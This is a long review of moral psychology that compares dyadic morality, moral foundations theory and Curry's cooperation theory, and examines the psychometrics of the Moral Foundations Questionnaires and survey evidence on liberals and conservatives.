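Spassena Koleva and Haidt made the most important objection in their 2012 reply to Gray. Scientists often appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that a theory should assume no more than it needs, but Koleva and Haidt preferred a rule usually credited to Einstein, that a theory should be as simple as possible but no simpler. If Gray stretches "harm" to cover everything people condemn, the word no longer explains why they condemn it. Haidt (2014), in *The Pursuit of Parsimony*, extends the complaint to social scientists who pursue simplicity too eagerly.

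Gray and colleagues use the word "harm" very broadly. To show how each foundation involves suffering, they include a betrayed friend's distress, the danger to soldiers whose comrade disobeys orders, a tainted soul and offended gods. If every bad effect counts as harm, the claim that people condemn what seems harmful hardly differs from the claim that they condemn what seems bad.

Suicide is a hard case for dyadic morality because the agent and the victim are the same person. Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Young gave American adults obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Perceived harm to the dead person, to others or to God did not significantly predict how wrong participants thought suicide was. The belief that suicide had tainted the person's soul did predict it, even among participants who were not religious. Gray replied that concerns about harm do predict these judgments,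 and *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2014) defends the original conclusion. But Gray lists a tainted soul as a kind of harm. The same answer can therefore count as evidence for sanctity or for harm, and more data will not settle the dispute until the two sides agree on how to classify a tainted soul.

Giner-Sorolla and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Moral Content Is Varied*. Critics had found acts that people condemn without seeming to perceive harm. Schein and Gray responded by widening the definition of perceived harm, which saved the theory by letting the person judging decide more of what counts as harmful. Researchers can still test the theory by asking people who suffers, how much and in what way, and checking whether the answers predict condemnation. But they have to say beforehand which answers would mean that a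 person perceives no harm.

In 2015 Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied to Schein and Gray on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). They compared dyadic morality to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which behaved differently during emissions tests. They wrote that Gray's group claims in the introductions and discussions of its papers that all morality reduces to harm, but that its experiments test only whether harm is the most important or common concern. Moral foundations theorists, they said, had never denied that this was true of educated Westerners. They also objected that Gray's group attacks a version of moral foundations theory with sealed-off modules, which its proponents do not hold.

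They also conceded that people judge acts by harm more often than by the other foundations, at least in the West, and that their own writing had sometimes made all the foundations sound equally important. They accepted dyadic completion as well.

Their complaint about the political experiments is strong. In 2015 Schein and Gray reported seven experiments in which liberals and conservatives made mostly similar judgments. Each had between 79 and 111 participants, and the conservative group included everyone who chose the middle of the scale. If two groups of 50 really differed by *d* = 0.3, an experiment of that size would detect the difference only about one time in three, so finding few significant differences is not much evidence that the groups are alike.

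Haidt, Graham and Ditto also pointed out that even if both sides care only about harm, someone still has to explain why they see harm in different things.

### Who is vulnerable?

In a 2026 paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, Gray and his collaborators offered an explanation and reported 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants. They argue that liberals and conservatives are both concerned with harm but make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to it. During a traffic stop, for example, a liberal may worry that the officer will hurt the driver, while a conservative may worry that the driver will hurt the officer.

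The researchers asked people how vulnerable various targets are, and sorted the targets into four groups: the environment, people treated as outsiders (such as undocumented immigrants), the powerful (such as police officers) and the divine. Liberals rated the environment and outsiders as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. Liberals also drew sharper contrasts between the vulnerable and the invulnerable, whereas conservatives saw people as more equally vulnerable. The ratings helped predict opinions on issues such as immigration and policing.

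This partly answers Haidt and his colleagues, because it predicts where each side will see harm. But someone who already admires the police may call them vulnerable for that reason, so an assumption about vulnerability could just as easily be a result of loyalty as an alternative explanation to it. An experiment that changed people's beliefs about how often officers are injured, then tested whether their moral judgments of a protest changed too, would be more convincing.

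The divine is a harder case for Gray. In the survey about minds that he and his colleagues relied on in 2012, people saw God as having a great deal of agency but little capacity to feel, which ought to make God a poor victim. A believer who says that God is vulnerable to harm may mean that nobody should insult God, which is the judgment the researchers are trying to explain. The studies also can't show who is actually most vulnerable, or whether vulnerability should decide how people are treated.

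### What brain scans can show

If one process produced all moral judgments, brain scans might show it. In Parkinson and colleagues' 2011 study of physical harm, dishonesty and sexual deviance, only one region, in the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex, was more active for stories judged wrong on all three topics than for neutral stories. It was also active for stories about harm and dishonesty that people did not judge wrong, so it does not respond only to immorality.

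In 2023 Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people as they judged violations of the moral foundations and of ordinary social norms. The moral violations all produced more activity than breaches of ordinary norms in brain regions that people use to think about other minds. But each foundation also had its own pattern of activity across the cortex, distinct enough for a computer to tell them apart. The patterns varied with people's politics.

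Both sides can claim this result, since Gray expects perceiving minds to matter in every moral judgment and Haidt expects the foundations to differ. Both predictions were fairly safe, because readers have to think about other minds to follow almost any story about people, and stories about different things produce different brain activity even when nobody judges them. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues, 2018) reports that ordinary disgust and moral disgust activated overlapping brain regions in 22 people, but the overlap came from disgusting details in the stories, not from the moral violations.

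A distinct pattern also doesn't show that a foundation is innate. Experienced readers respond differently to letters and faces, though humans did not evolve to read. And people who perceive harm in both assault and flag burning might still show different patterns for the two, because they imagine a different victim in each case.

Researchers could learn more by interfering with one process and seeing which judgments change. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in thinking about other minds. People then paid less attention to intentions and more to consequences. If the same pulses changed judgments of poisoning but not of incest, that would be evidence for two processes, although it wouldn't show that there are six.

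The search for a single moral process may be misguided. In *The rise of moral cognition* (2014), Joshua Greene compares morality to vehicles. A bicycle and a sailing boat share hardly any machinery, but both are vehicles because they are used for transport. Greene thinks morality is likewise unified by its function, not by a mechanism in the mind.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry thinks this function is cooperation. He starts from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In some games one person can gain only what another loses, but in others both can gain, or at least avoid a loss, if they coordinate. Curry argues that people repeatedly face several problems of this second sort, and that morality is the set of instincts and customs that solve them. He and his colleagues list seven such problems.

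| Problem | What people come to praise | Closest foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Family values | Care, in part |
| Working together for a shared gain | Loyalty to the group | Loyalty |
| Trading favours over time | Reciprocity | Fairness |
| Winning a contest without a fight | Bravery | None |
| Yielding without a fight | Deference | Authority |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fair division | Fairness or equality |
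| Deciding who keeps something | Respect for property | Ownership (proposed) |

Each type of cooperation has its own mathematical model. For helping relatives, biologists use the same formula as for reciprocal altruism, but replace the chance that the favour is returned with *r*, the degree of relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so evolution should favour helping a full sister when she gains more than twice what the helper loses.

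The cooperation account derives respect for property from a game about fighting. Suppose two herders want a waterhole worth 10 units, and a serious injury means losing 30. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the waterhole or being injured, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. If everyone follows the rule that whoever arrived first keeps the waterhole, the first herder gets 10 and the newcomer gets 0. A newcomer who fights can expect −10, so respecting the rule is better as long as others will defend what they have. But the opposite rule, that the newcomer always takes the waterhole, would prevent fights just as well. The game can explain why a society needs some rule about possession, but not which rule is just.

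Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory in 2019 on anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. They looked for descriptions of the seven kinds of behaviour and noted whether the people concerned thought the behaviour good or bad. They could tell which in 962 cases, and in 961 the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed he wasn't afraid of the owner. Curry's team interpreted this as people valuing bravery over respect for property.

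The sample covered every major region of the world and, unlike most research on moral foundations, didn't depend on Western questionnaires. The results are strong evidence that people widely approve of these kinds of cooperation, but much weaker evidence that morality is nothing else, because the researchers were looking for cooperation. A search for rules about menstruation, corpses and forbidden food would have found many of those too.

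Unlike the foundations, Curry's list separates family from group and includes bravery and property. It has no general foundation of care, so kindness to a stranger who can never repay it has to come from one of the other types, perhaps as misdirected concern for relatives. It also omits sanctity. Curry and others have proposed that simple types combine, as chemical elements do, which gives 21 possible pairs. Filial piety, for example, combines family with deference. These combinations account for many more virtues without adding to the list, but they don't obviously explain sanctity rules such as the one against eating pork.

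Defenders of the cooperation theory could say that a food taboo helps people show that they belong. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler found some evidence for this in 2003. Nineteenth-century American religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, such as giving up certain foods, while secular communes showed no such pattern. But "cooperation", like "harm", can be defined too broadly. If every shared rule counts as cooperation because people share it, no rule could be evidence against the theory.

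### What would decide between them

Gray's theory is about what goes on in people's minds, and Curry's is mainly about why morality exists, so both could be true. Evolution might have given people a sense of harm because it helped them cooperate. Moral foundations theory makes both kinds of claim, so it can conflict with either theory.

To test sanctity against Gray's theory, researchers need an act that people condemn even though they think nobody suffers. For example, the last follower of a forgotten religion, alone on an island, might smear filth on its shrine and die the next day. Researchers could ask some participants how wrong this was, and others whether it left anyone worse off, including a god or the man himself. Both sides would have to agree in advance whether a tainted soul counts as harm. Researchers could also vary the story, making suffering more believable in some versions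 and replacing the filth with clean paint in others. Gray would be right about sanctity if condemnation rose and fell only with perceived suffering. If the filth made a difference while perceived suffering stayed the same, harm wouldn't fully explain sanctity. Loyalty and authority would need similar tests.

Testing Curry's theory requires evidence about whole societies. Researchers could list the moral rules of many societies without looking for any particular theme, and have people who don't know the theory judge which rules help anyone to cooperate. A few rules that don't help wouldn't refute the theory, because customs sometimes outlive their use. But the theory would be hard to defend if unrelated societies repeatedly invented the same rules about corpses and menstruation, and groups that kept those rules cooperated no better than groups that had dropped them.

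## How the foundations are measured

Psychologists can't observe a foundation directly, so they mostly infer how much people care about loyalty or sanctity from what people say about themselves, usually on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ).

The MFQ has two parts of 16 items each. In the first part, people rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone was cruel are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second part, they rate statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has three items in each part. The two remaining items are used to identify people who aren't paying attention, for example by checking whether they think being good at math matters to right and wrong.

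### Scoring one person

Suppose Rosa, a nurse who doesn't believe in God, fills in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) and scores it using the instructions provided.

| | Relevance answers | Agreement answers | Total (out of 30) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 22 | 3.67 |
| Fairness | 3, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 1 | 19 | 3.17 |
| Loyalty | 1, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 3 | 15 | 2.50 |
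| Authority | 2, 2, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 14 | 2.33 |
| Sanctity | 2, 3, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 1.50 |

Her care total is 4 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 22, and dividing by six items gives 3.67. Many researchers then combine the foundations, as in *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*. Rosa's individualizing average, which combines care and fairness, is (3.67 + 3.17) / 2 = 3.42. Her binding average, which combines loyalty, authority and sanctity, is (2.50 + 2.33 + 1.50) / 3 = 2.11. The form lists average totals for politically moderate Americans of 20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6 on the five foundations, or 3.39 for individualizing and 2.51 for binding. Compared with them, Rosa is typical on individualizing and somewhat low on binding. These scores describe what she says matters to her, and higher ones would not make her a better person.

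Some of her answers may not reflect the foundations they are scored under. She gave a 1 to the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being, because she accepts killing in self-defence. That lowers her care score, though she may feel as much compassion as a pacifist does. The same problem may affect her 0, which was for whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of.

The relevance items also fit poorly with the theory's intuitionism, the view that quick feelings produce most moral judgments and that people are poor at explaining them. If that view is right, respondents may not know which considerations influence them. The agreement items were supposed to be more concrete, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that most of them are general statements too.

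### Reliability, factors and invariance

A reliable scale gives consistent results. If six items all measure concern for loyalty, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. The usual index of this is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary by similar amounts, it depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

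Six items that correlate at 0.2 on average give an alpha of 0.60. Four such items give 0.50, and two give 0.33. Longer scales do better because random errors in individual answers tend to cancel out. Haidt writes on his website, The Righteous Mind, that he and his colleagues won't endorse any version of the MFQ with fewer than 20 items. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.70, but a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing, since asking the same question six times in slightly different words can also raise it.

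Factor analysis uses all the items at once to estimate how many underlying variables, called factors, would explain why some answers rise and fall together. An item's loading measures how closely it is tied to a factor. If two items have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on the loyalty factor, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If an authority item has a loading of 0.6 on its own factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, it should correlate with the first loyalty item at 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which factor, then check how well the predicted correlations match the real ones.

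Researchers usually report at least two measures of how well a model fits the data. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, adjusted for the model's complexity, and should be below about 0.06. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related, and should be above 0.95, though some researchers accept 0.90.

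Before comparing groups, researchers also need to check for measurement invariance. For example, Germans and Americans might value loyalty equally, but Germans might be more reluctant to say they are proud of their country's history. If Germans answered that item 1.5 points lower, their average over the six loyalty items would be 0.25 lower. To test for invariance, researchers first check whether the same items cluster together in every group, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people with the same level of a factor give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Comparing two countries' averages is only safe if the last test succeeds, at least approximately.

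### How the MFQ did

In 2011 Graham, Haidt and others analyzed the answers of 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. They tried models with between one and six factors, and the best had five correlated factors, one for each foundation. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) points out that this model's fit was mixed. The RMSEA was good at 0.046, but the CFI was only 0.824. The two measures can diverge because the CFI compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and if the items correlate weakly, even a decent model can't improve on that by much.

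Zakharin and Bates also collected results from other studies. These are some of the figures for the five-factor model:

| Sample | People | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | 0.850 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.829 |
| Finland, representative sample | 874 | 0.749 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | 0.681 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | 0.679 |

None of these values comes close to 0.95. In several of these studies the five-factor model fit better than the alternatives, but all the models fit poorly.

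Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier had worse results with the 20-item version, which 8,055 people in 27 countries answered. In each of the first nine countries they analyzed, the five-factor model gave impossible results, including correlations above 1 between foundations. This tends to happen when a model has more factors than researchers can distinguish from the answers. They acknowledged that the full questionnaire or larger samples might have given better results.

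*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) reports that the model is stable across 30 societies. According to Zakharin and Bates, that analysis used only the relevance items, and the CFI was 0.94 in both Western and non-Western countries. Leaving out the agreement items may explain much of the improvement over the full Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). Some people rate everything as highly relevant but agree with few statements, so items with the same format correlate even when they have nothing else in common. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) found that their model fit the full MFQ much better among 464,229 people once it allowed for the two kinds of item.

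Zakharin and Bates also allowed for the two formats but still needed more than five factors. Across five studies with 11,496 people in total, they kept care and fairness, split loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, split sanctity into "purity" and "sanctity", and narrowed authority to respect for hierarchy. Their model also included individualizing and binding factors, a left–right "tilt", and a general factor for people who agree with everything.

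A model with this many parts will nearly always fit better than a simple one. To guard against overfitting, Zakharin and Bates built the model on a British sample and then tested it on four others, including people from the United States, Australia and China. It fit all of them well. This is good evidence about how the 30 items work, but weaker evidence that there are seven foundations, because the new factors depend on which items are in the MFQ. If it had included three statements about loyalty to friends, there might have been eight.

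For *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave a Dutch translation of the 20-item version to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium. The alphas ranged from 0.41 for fairness to 0.53 for authority. By the formula above, an alpha of 0.41 from four items means an average correlation of about 0.15, and even six such items would reach only about 0.51. De Buck and Pauwels couldn't get the five-factor model to work because the fairness and sanctity factors were too closely correlated. A simpler three-factor model had a CFI of 0.72, and its loadings differed between men and women. They recommend that researchers stop using the 20-item version.

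The sanctity items have another problem. Don Davis and colleagues reported in 2017 that the MFQ's purity scale works differently for religious and non-religious people. Rosa's answers suggest how this could happen. If her devout sister gave the same answers to every item except the one about God's approval, which she rated 5, her sanctity average would be 2.33 to Rosa's 1.50. Yet the sisters might feel the same about corpses, chastity and vandalized churches, and differ only over whether God exists.

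### How Atari and colleagues built the MFQ-2

For the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance items and wrote 116 new statements. They cut these to 90, then 71, then 50, after surveys in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. Then 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 200 in each, answered the 50. The final questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each of its six scales, and people rate how well each one describes them from 1 to 5.

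The researchers had the statements translated for each country, but their paper lists the Kenyan and Nigerian versions as English and the Moroccan version as Spanish. The samples matched national figures for age and gender more closely than visitors to a psychology website would, but probably overrepresented educated internet users.

The biggest change was to replace fairness with equality (roughly, equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). If these were one foundation, people who scored high on one should also have scored high on the other. But the average correlation was only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. This is solid support for scoring them separately, at least in Belgium, where the two were almost uncorrelated.

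The new questionnaire fit well when Atari and colleagues let items load on more than one factor (CFI 0.979, RMSEA 0.024). A stricter confirmatory model across the 19 countries had a CFI of 0.896 and an RMSEA of 0.052. That fit is much better than most results for the MFQ, but the CFI is just below the more lenient standard. Some items also loaded on unexpected foundations. A statement about the loyalty of a sports team's members loaded 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority, and one about treating the body as a temple was more closely related to authority than to sanctity.

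Reliability was good for the six scales, with average values between 0.82 and 0.90 on omega, an index that Atari and colleagues prefer because it makes fewer assumptions than alpha. Alpha values can be lower, and *The immorality of too much money* (2025) reports 0.68 for proportionality in Belgium and for purity in both Belgium and Argentina.

The equality scale's high reliability comes partly from repetition. All six statements are about money, rewards or resources. One is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and another, almost identical, is that society would have fewer problems if everyone did. Someone who cares passionately about equal rights but doesn't object to large differences in wealth would therefore get a low score.

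Agreeing with any of the 36 statements also raises a score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on every foundation. In one of the studies, equality scores correlated at 0.42 with a separate measure of the belief that rewards should follow merit, nearly as strongly as proportionality scores did (0.50). People who want equal incomes would presumably reject that belief, so some of the correlation with equality may come from a habit of agreeing.

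The MFQ-2 did well on invariance except on its purity scale, which measures sanctity. Atari and colleagues treated a scale as comparable across countries if no more than 25 percent of its item parameters differed between them. For purity, 39.5 percent of the parameters for average answers differed, while loyalty only just passed at 24.6 percent. Purity also shows the widest gap between religious groups, with Muslims averaging 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Some of that gap is surely real, since religions teach people to value chastity, but its size is harder to trust because the statements may mean different things to each group.

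The researchers also looked at whether the scales form two groups, individualizing and binding. They did in Ireland and New Zealand, where equality joined care and proportionality joined the binding foundations, but in 16 of the 19 countries all six scales formed a single cluster. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) similarly reports that the answers of more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana supported the six foundations but gave no strong support for the two larger groups. Averages like Rosa's last two may therefore be sensible for an American nurse but misleading for a Ghanaian.

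Other translations have mostly held up. *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) found acceptable fit for six factors among 765 people in Poland. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) reports adequate reliability in four studies. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, published in March 2026, is so far only a plan, registered before any data were collected. The researchers intend to recruit about 1,200 people and test whether loyalty should split into loyalty to groups and loyalty to country, much as Zakharin and Bates found. Participants will first have to unscramble a nonsense word, to keep out AI agents that fill in surveys for money.

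*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, finds little evidence that the original MFQ's structure holds outside Western countries, and better evidence for the MFQ-2.

### Vignettes, prices and word counts

Other instruments depend less on people's general descriptions of themselves.

| Instrument | What people do | What else could affect the score |
|---|---|---|
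| MFQ | Rate considerations and general statements | How they like to see themselves |
| MFQ-2 | Say how well statements describe them | A habit of agreeing |
| Vignettes | Judge how wrong a described act is | General strictness |
| Sacredness scale | Name a price for doing something wrong | Wealth, or dislike of the exercise |
| Word lists | Nothing, because researchers analyze existing texts | The topic of the text |

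In 2015 Scott Clifford and colleagues published 132 vignettes, short descriptions of acts that each violate one foundation. People judging a vignette react to a particular act, which is what the theory is about, and don't have to know why they react as they do. Acts that violate only one foundation are hard to write. Spitting on a general's grave, for example, could violate loyalty, authority and sanctity. The acts can also differ in how weird or severe they are, and Gray criticizes many experiments on sanctity for this.

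The Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale lists 20 unpleasant acts, four for each of five foundations, such as kicking a dog hard in the head. People say how much money they would need to do each one. The idea is that people treat a value as sacred if they refuse to trade it for money. In the Ghent study, the options were €0, €10, €100, €1,000, €10,000, €100,000, €1 million and never for any amount.

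De Buck and Pauwels found that the five-factor model fit this scale far better than it fit the MFQ, with a CFI of 0.94. But when they grouped the foundations into three, the groups correlated at between 0.71 and 0.84. Someone who refuses to kick a dog for a million euros will probably refuse most of the other offers too, so the scale may largely measure a general unwillingness to do wrong for money. Its scores correlated with the matching MFQ scores at only 0.32 to 0.50. Two measures of the same foundations should correlate more strongly, especially after correction for the unreliability of both.

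Word lists don't require anyone to answer questions, so researchers can use them to study people who have died or politicians who wouldn't fill in a questionnaire. The best known is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words associated with each foundation for a computer to count. *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary* (Husson, 2024) describes translating it into French, German, Italian and Spanish and applying it to party manifestos from 31 elections in nine European countries. But word counts can mislead, since a manifesto that promises better "health care" is not necessarily more compassionate than one that promises better hospitals. The Moral Computing Lab lists a paper in press by Stecker and Hopp. According to its title, different measurements of moral foundations "fail to converge" on manifestos in several languages.

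### Do the scores predict what people do?

Atari and colleagues compared how well the MFQ and the MFQ-2 predicted 30 other scores, including empathy, religiosity and authoritarianism. On average, the MFQ explained 30 percent of the variation in these scores and the MFQ-2 explained 37 percent. However, the other scores also came from questionnaires, and people who say on one questionnaire that they value compassion will probably say on another that they feel it.

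Everyday behaviour is much harder to predict. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) note in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* that earlier studies of particular kinds of moral behaviour had found correlations no higher than 0.2 to 0.3, or 4 to 9 percent of the variation. In three studies of their own, they compared people's scores on the MFQ and on a questionnaire based on Curry's cooperation theory with their self-reported behaviour, such as volunteering and following Covid-19 rules. Both questionnaires predicted this behaviour poorly, though values worded to fit the particular situation did somewhat better.

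Van den Berg's team thinks this is what we should expect. Before a value can affect behaviour, a person has to notice that it is at stake, judge what to do, form an intention and then act on it. If each step succeeded 70 percent of the time, the value would affect behaviour only 24 percent of the time. People also rank their values differently in different situations. In one of the team's examples, a civil servant who puts fairness before loyalty refuses to bend the rules to get a friend a permit. But if that friend and a stranger were both drowning, he would probably save the friend rather than toss a coin.

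A single act, like a single question, is an unreliable measure of a person. Rosa might skip a blood donation because she has a cold. Suppose care scores correlate at 0.15 with each of ten kind acts, and the acts correlate with each other at 0.2. Care scores would then correlate at about 0.28 with the total number of kind acts. Most of the variation would still be unexplained, but the example shows that a score can be weakly linked to one act and more strongly linked to how someone generally behaves. A fairer test would record many acts by the same people without relying on their own reports.

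Morality also comes up less in conversation than people think. For *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Matthias Mehl and others analyzed about 51,000 short recordings from the daily lives of 542 people. Only 4.7 percent of the recorded conversations touched on morality. In a separate survey, people guessed that 21.5 percent of their own conversations did. The recordings don't capture moral judgments that people keep to themselves. But moral foundations theorists use gossip as evidence for what counts as a foundation, and the recordings suggest that there is less of it than they might have assumed.

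### What a poor fit can and can't show

When a factor model fits badly, the foundation scores are hard to interpret. If the answers of students in Ghent don't distinguish fairness from sanctity, researchers can't use them to show that one predicts an outcome and the other doesn't. Without measurement invariance, a difference between two countries' averages may come from differences in how people read the items.

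Factor analysis does not directly test the foundations themselves, because it detects ways in which people differ, and a foundation is supposed to be something they share. If everyone cared equally about suffering, differences in the answers to the care items would be mostly noise, and no care factor would appear. Similarly, the heritability of finger number is close to zero, even though genes shape the hand, because people differ very little in the relevant genes. A good theory can also have a bad questionnaire, and the improvement from allowing for the two item formats suggests that the MFQ's design was part of the problem.

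A perfect fit to the questionnaire data wouldn't be strong evidence that the foundations evolved either. A questionnaire about three rival football clubs would probably produce three very clear factors, even though people didn't evolve to support particular clubs.

Still, moral foundations theorists can't dismiss factor analysis when it goes against them. They presented the 2011 results as support for five kinds of moral concern, and they divided fairness in 2023 partly because questionnaire answers separated equality from proportionality. By the same standard, answers from other countries that don't separate loyalty, authority and sanctity are evidence against treating the three as distinct foundations. Theorists who want to keep them distinct need other evidence, such as experiments like those that separate care from fairness.

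## What surveys show about political groups

Moral foundations theory owes much of its fame to a claim about American politics. Haidt and Graham wrote in 2007 that, as a first approximation, liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. They concluded that conservatives have many concerns that liberals "simply do not recognize as moral concerns".

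In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) tested two comparative predictions in four studies. They predicted that liberals would score higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also predicted that liberals would rate care and fairness well above the other three, while conservatives would rate all five more equally. Even if both predictions were true, liberals could still value loyalty and conservatives could still hate cruelty, and the predictions would not show which side has the better values.

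### Ratings and statements

In the first study, 1,613 volunteers on the psychology website Project Implicit rated the relevance of 15 considerations from 0 to 5, much as in the first part of the MFQ. Of these, 902 called themselves liberal, 366 moderate and 264 conservative. The researchers avoided obviously partisan subjects. For example, they asked about people being denied their rights but didn't mention gun rights or gay rights.

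Liberals and conservatives differed in the predicted direction on all five foundations. After the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and income, politics still predicted every score, with an average standardized effect of 0.25. The other four characteristics each had an average effect below 0.10. The pattern was similar among Americans, Britons and everyone else. But people across the political range considered care and fairness highly relevant, and the differences were largest between the extremes.

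Graham and colleagues accepted that such ratings may show only what people believe about their own judgments. So in the second study 2,212 Americans also said how far they agreed with moral statements, such as that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with because it is his duty. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, later published the average scores, again out of 5:

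| | Relevance: liberals | Relevance: conservatives | Agreement: liberals | Agreement: conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Sanctity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 3.04 |

Averaging the five relevance scores gives 3.03 for both liberals and conservatives, so neither group moralizes more on this measure. They do spread their concern differently across the foundations. On the agreement statements, conservatives averaged 3.02 for care and fairness and 2.98 for the three binding foundations, while liberals averaged 3.65 and 1.96 respectively.

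The conservatives' equal scores depend heavily on the wording of the questions, so they are weak evidence that conservatives rate all five foundations equally. Almost anyone can agree that children should learn respect for authority, but it is much harder to agree that killing a human being can never be right, because that rules out self-defence. If the researchers had asked instead whether it is wrong to torture children, everyone's care score would have gone up and the conservatives' scores would no longer have been equal. The difference between liberals and conservatives is more reliable, because both groups answered the same questions.

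Even that difference may be somewhat inflated in the agreement scores, because people could answer some of the statements based on their politics rather than a deeper moral sensitivity. One sanctity statement was that the government should help people live virtuously and avoid sin, and one authority statement was that men and women have different roles in society.

Participants also did a timed sorting task that measured how readily they associated themselves with liberal or conservative politicians. Their scores correlated at 0.63 with the political labels they had chosen and showed the same pattern across the foundations, so the result does not depend on what people mean by "liberal".

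### A price for slapping your father

For the third study, visitors to YourMorals.org filled in an early version of the Sacredness Scale, which listed 26 acts. They had to assume that nobody would find out and that nothing bad would happen to them. The acts included sticking a pin into a child's palm, throwing out a box of ballots to help a candidate, burning the national flag in private, and slapping one's father (with his permission) in a comedy sketch. One of the sanctity items was signing a piece of paper that sold one's soul to whoever held it.

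The main analysis covered 6,619 people, of whom 4,679 were liberal and 1,093 conservative. Conservatives demanded much more than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or sanctity. Liberals demanded slightly more to violate care. (Libertarians, whom the researchers analyzed separately, were the least likely to refuse outright on any foundation.)

The results did not support the prediction about care and fairness once the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance. Conservatism was then associated with slightly *higher* prices for violating care (0.06) and fairness (0.07). Graham and colleagues suggested that conservatives are more reluctant to trade any moral rule for money, and that this reluctance had raised their scores on every foundation.

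This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and it also affects how to interpret the study's other results. If conservatives dislike all such offers, some of their reluctance to burn a flag comes from that dislike rather than from loyalty. The adjusted effects were 0.42 for loyalty, 0.31 for authority and only 0.11 for sanctity. A general reluctance of 0.06 or 0.07 would account for more than half of the sanctity effect but only a small part of the loyalty effect. The researchers also had no data on income, which surely affects how tempting $10,000 is.

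### Sermons

To study how people talk about morality in public, which questionnaires and imaginary bribes don't show, the researchers first looked at speeches from party conventions. These had too many policy proposals and appeals to the centre, so the researchers used sermons instead. They collected 69 from Unitarian churches, the most liberal denomination in the classifications they consulted, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, the most conservative major one.

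They compiled the first version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, with 295 words and word stems, and used it to analyze the sermons. Four readers, who didn't know where each passage came from, then read 3,281 uses of the 23 words that differed most between the two churches. The readers scored each use 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it and 0 if it did neither.

| | Unitarian: % of words | Baptist: % of words | Unitarian: score in context | Baptist: score in context |
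|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The word counts matched the prediction for every foundation except loyalty, where they showed a strong difference in the opposite direction. Reading the passages reversed that result, because Unitarians often used words such as "individual" to praise independence from the group.

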